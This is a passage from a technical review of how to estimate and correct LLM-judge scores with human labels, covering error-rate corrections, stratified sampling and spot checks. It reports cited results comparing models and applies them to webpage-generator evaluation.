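The error-rate formula estimates the true gap between two models by dividing the judge's gap by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, part of its gap is false, and the division magnifies that part too, making it five times as large when *J* is 0.2. Fiedler shows that the weighted form has the same problem, because it must also multiply by 1/*J* when the labels come from another model.

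Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions whose known answers took the place of human labels. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
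| Error-rate formula, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate formula, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted form, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge scored it almost 13 points behind Qwen. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that clearly excluded the true difference. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Self-preference doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma 4 31B, when used as the judge, also underrated Gemma 3, a model from its own family.

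The mathematics result is in some ways more worrying, because checking the error rates would not have prevented the mistake. The judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead, although the models were practically equal.

Separate labels and the weighted form gave the best results overall, but they overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about ten points. The estimate was almost the same with the other judge (13.7 points), so the labelled questions are a more likely cause than the judge. When a judge is poor, the weighted form relies mainly on the labelled items, so chance in which items were selected affects the result.

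A judge's error rates may differ between webpage generators. Suppose generators M and N both produce good pages 70% of the time, and a judge that reads code passes 95% of the good pages from each. It also passes 40% of M's bad pages and 60% of N's. The judge then passes 78.5% of M's pages and 84.5% of N's, giving N a false lead of six points. Correcting both figures with error rates measured on M's pages changes them to 70% and 81%, which increases the false lead to 11 points.

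Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals. This requires labels for each model, so a shared set saves much less labeling than expected. A team might still need fewer labels later if it first showed that a particular judge's sensitivity and specificity are similar across a particular group of models.

### Choosing which items people label

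All the methods so far use the judge to adjust a result after people have labelled a random sample. A team can instead use the judge's scores beforehand to choose a more representative sample. For 2,000 webpages and 200 human labels, this would work as follows:

1. Sort the pages by the judge's score and divide them into ten groups of 200.
2. Pick 20 pages at random from each group for people to label.
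3. Average the human labels.

The judge's scores don't enter the final figure. They only prevent the sample from containing too many high-scoring or low-scoring pages by chance.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of this sampling method with that of adjusting the result. The tests used three collections of human preferences between text answers, with 648 to 2,870 items each, and 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had checked against cited sources. In the main tests, people labelled a quarter of the items.

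Sorting into ten groups helped throughout. Without it, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for over half of the question-answering systems. Also adjusting the result helped very little. The best possible linear adjustment, calculated from all the hidden labels, reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. With a version that a team could use in practice, the change ranged from a 2.5% reduction in error to a 0.5% increase.

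The adjustment still helps if the team doesn't sort the items first. In that case, it reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. Sorting and adjusting use largely the same information, so a team that does one gains little from also doing the other. In the previous section's example, choosing pages to label from those the judge passed and those it failed, in proportion to the size of each group, would give a standard error of 2.6 points, the same as the weighted correction.

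Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling because it needs no fitted formula or pilot study. They suggest five to ten groups, or fewer if labels are scarce. One collection had four task types, so ten groups per type made 40 groups. With only 100 labels, 30 of those groups had two labels each, and five groups per type worked better.

Sending people more of the items with uncertain judge scores reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. For that system, the judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly good, so the method cut the group's share from 25 labels to five. People accepted only 77% of the answers in that group. A webpage judge that reads code could likewise give high, confident scores to pages with hidden faults, which are the pages that people most need to test.

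A pilot study could find such groups, but it uses up some of the labels. Liu and colleagues spent about a fifth of the budget on a pilot, then averaged the allocation it suggested with the one based on the judge's uncertainty. This gave lower error than the uncertainty-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by 7%. But on the preference data, it helped in only one of eight tests. The usual 95% intervals also became too narrow, containing the true value only 88% to 94% of the time on the question-answering systems.

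**Choosing the best system.** A sampling method can give better estimates for most systems without being better at identifying the best one. With 100 labels per system, proportional sampling picked the wrong winner among the 19 systems in 10.1% of repeats, compared with 14.2% for uncertainty-based sampling. With 350 labels, the rates fell to 0.16% and 0.74%. A team that wants to find the best system should therefore test how often its sampling method picks the right one, using old, fully labeled data if it has any.

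**Labels for a spot check.** Choosing which items people label can also help a team measure how well a judge agrees with people. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) drew 20 random sets of items and used other models' scores in place of human ones. They then had people label the set on which the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. In tests on 15 sets of human ratings of text, with 5 to 50 labels, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random choice. But it gave the more accurate estimate in only 53.8% of individual trials, so a team that runs one spot check would often do just as well with a random sample. The method also assumes that the judge's agreement with other models varies between samples in the same way as its agreement with people, which may not hold if the models miss the same things.

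### Applying the results to webpages

Random sampling and separate labels should also help with webpages, because their benefits are statistical and don't depend on the type of material. Scoring two generators on the same requests should help too, as long as some requests are harder than others for both. Sorting pages into groups by the judge's score will help to the extent that the score predicts the human one, and it carries little risk if people label the same share of every group.

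The savings depend on the judge, but the webpage results in earlier sections allow a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between judge and human scores on 80 difficult pages, which would save about 42% of the labels needed to estimate an average score. The correlation of 0.50 in *WebMMU* would save 25%. On the small tasks in WebDevJudge-Unit, the published error rates imply a saving of about 25% with GPT-4.1 reading the code and 26% with UI-TARS-1.5 operating the page. These two judges have opposite biases, but that makes almost no difference to the savings because the correction removes the biases.

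These estimates assume many unlabelled pages and concern one generator's average. The reduction in labelling could be much smaller when comparing two generators, as it was in translation. A correlation of 0.25 for the difference between two generators' pages would reduce the number of labelled requests needed only from 200 to about 188.
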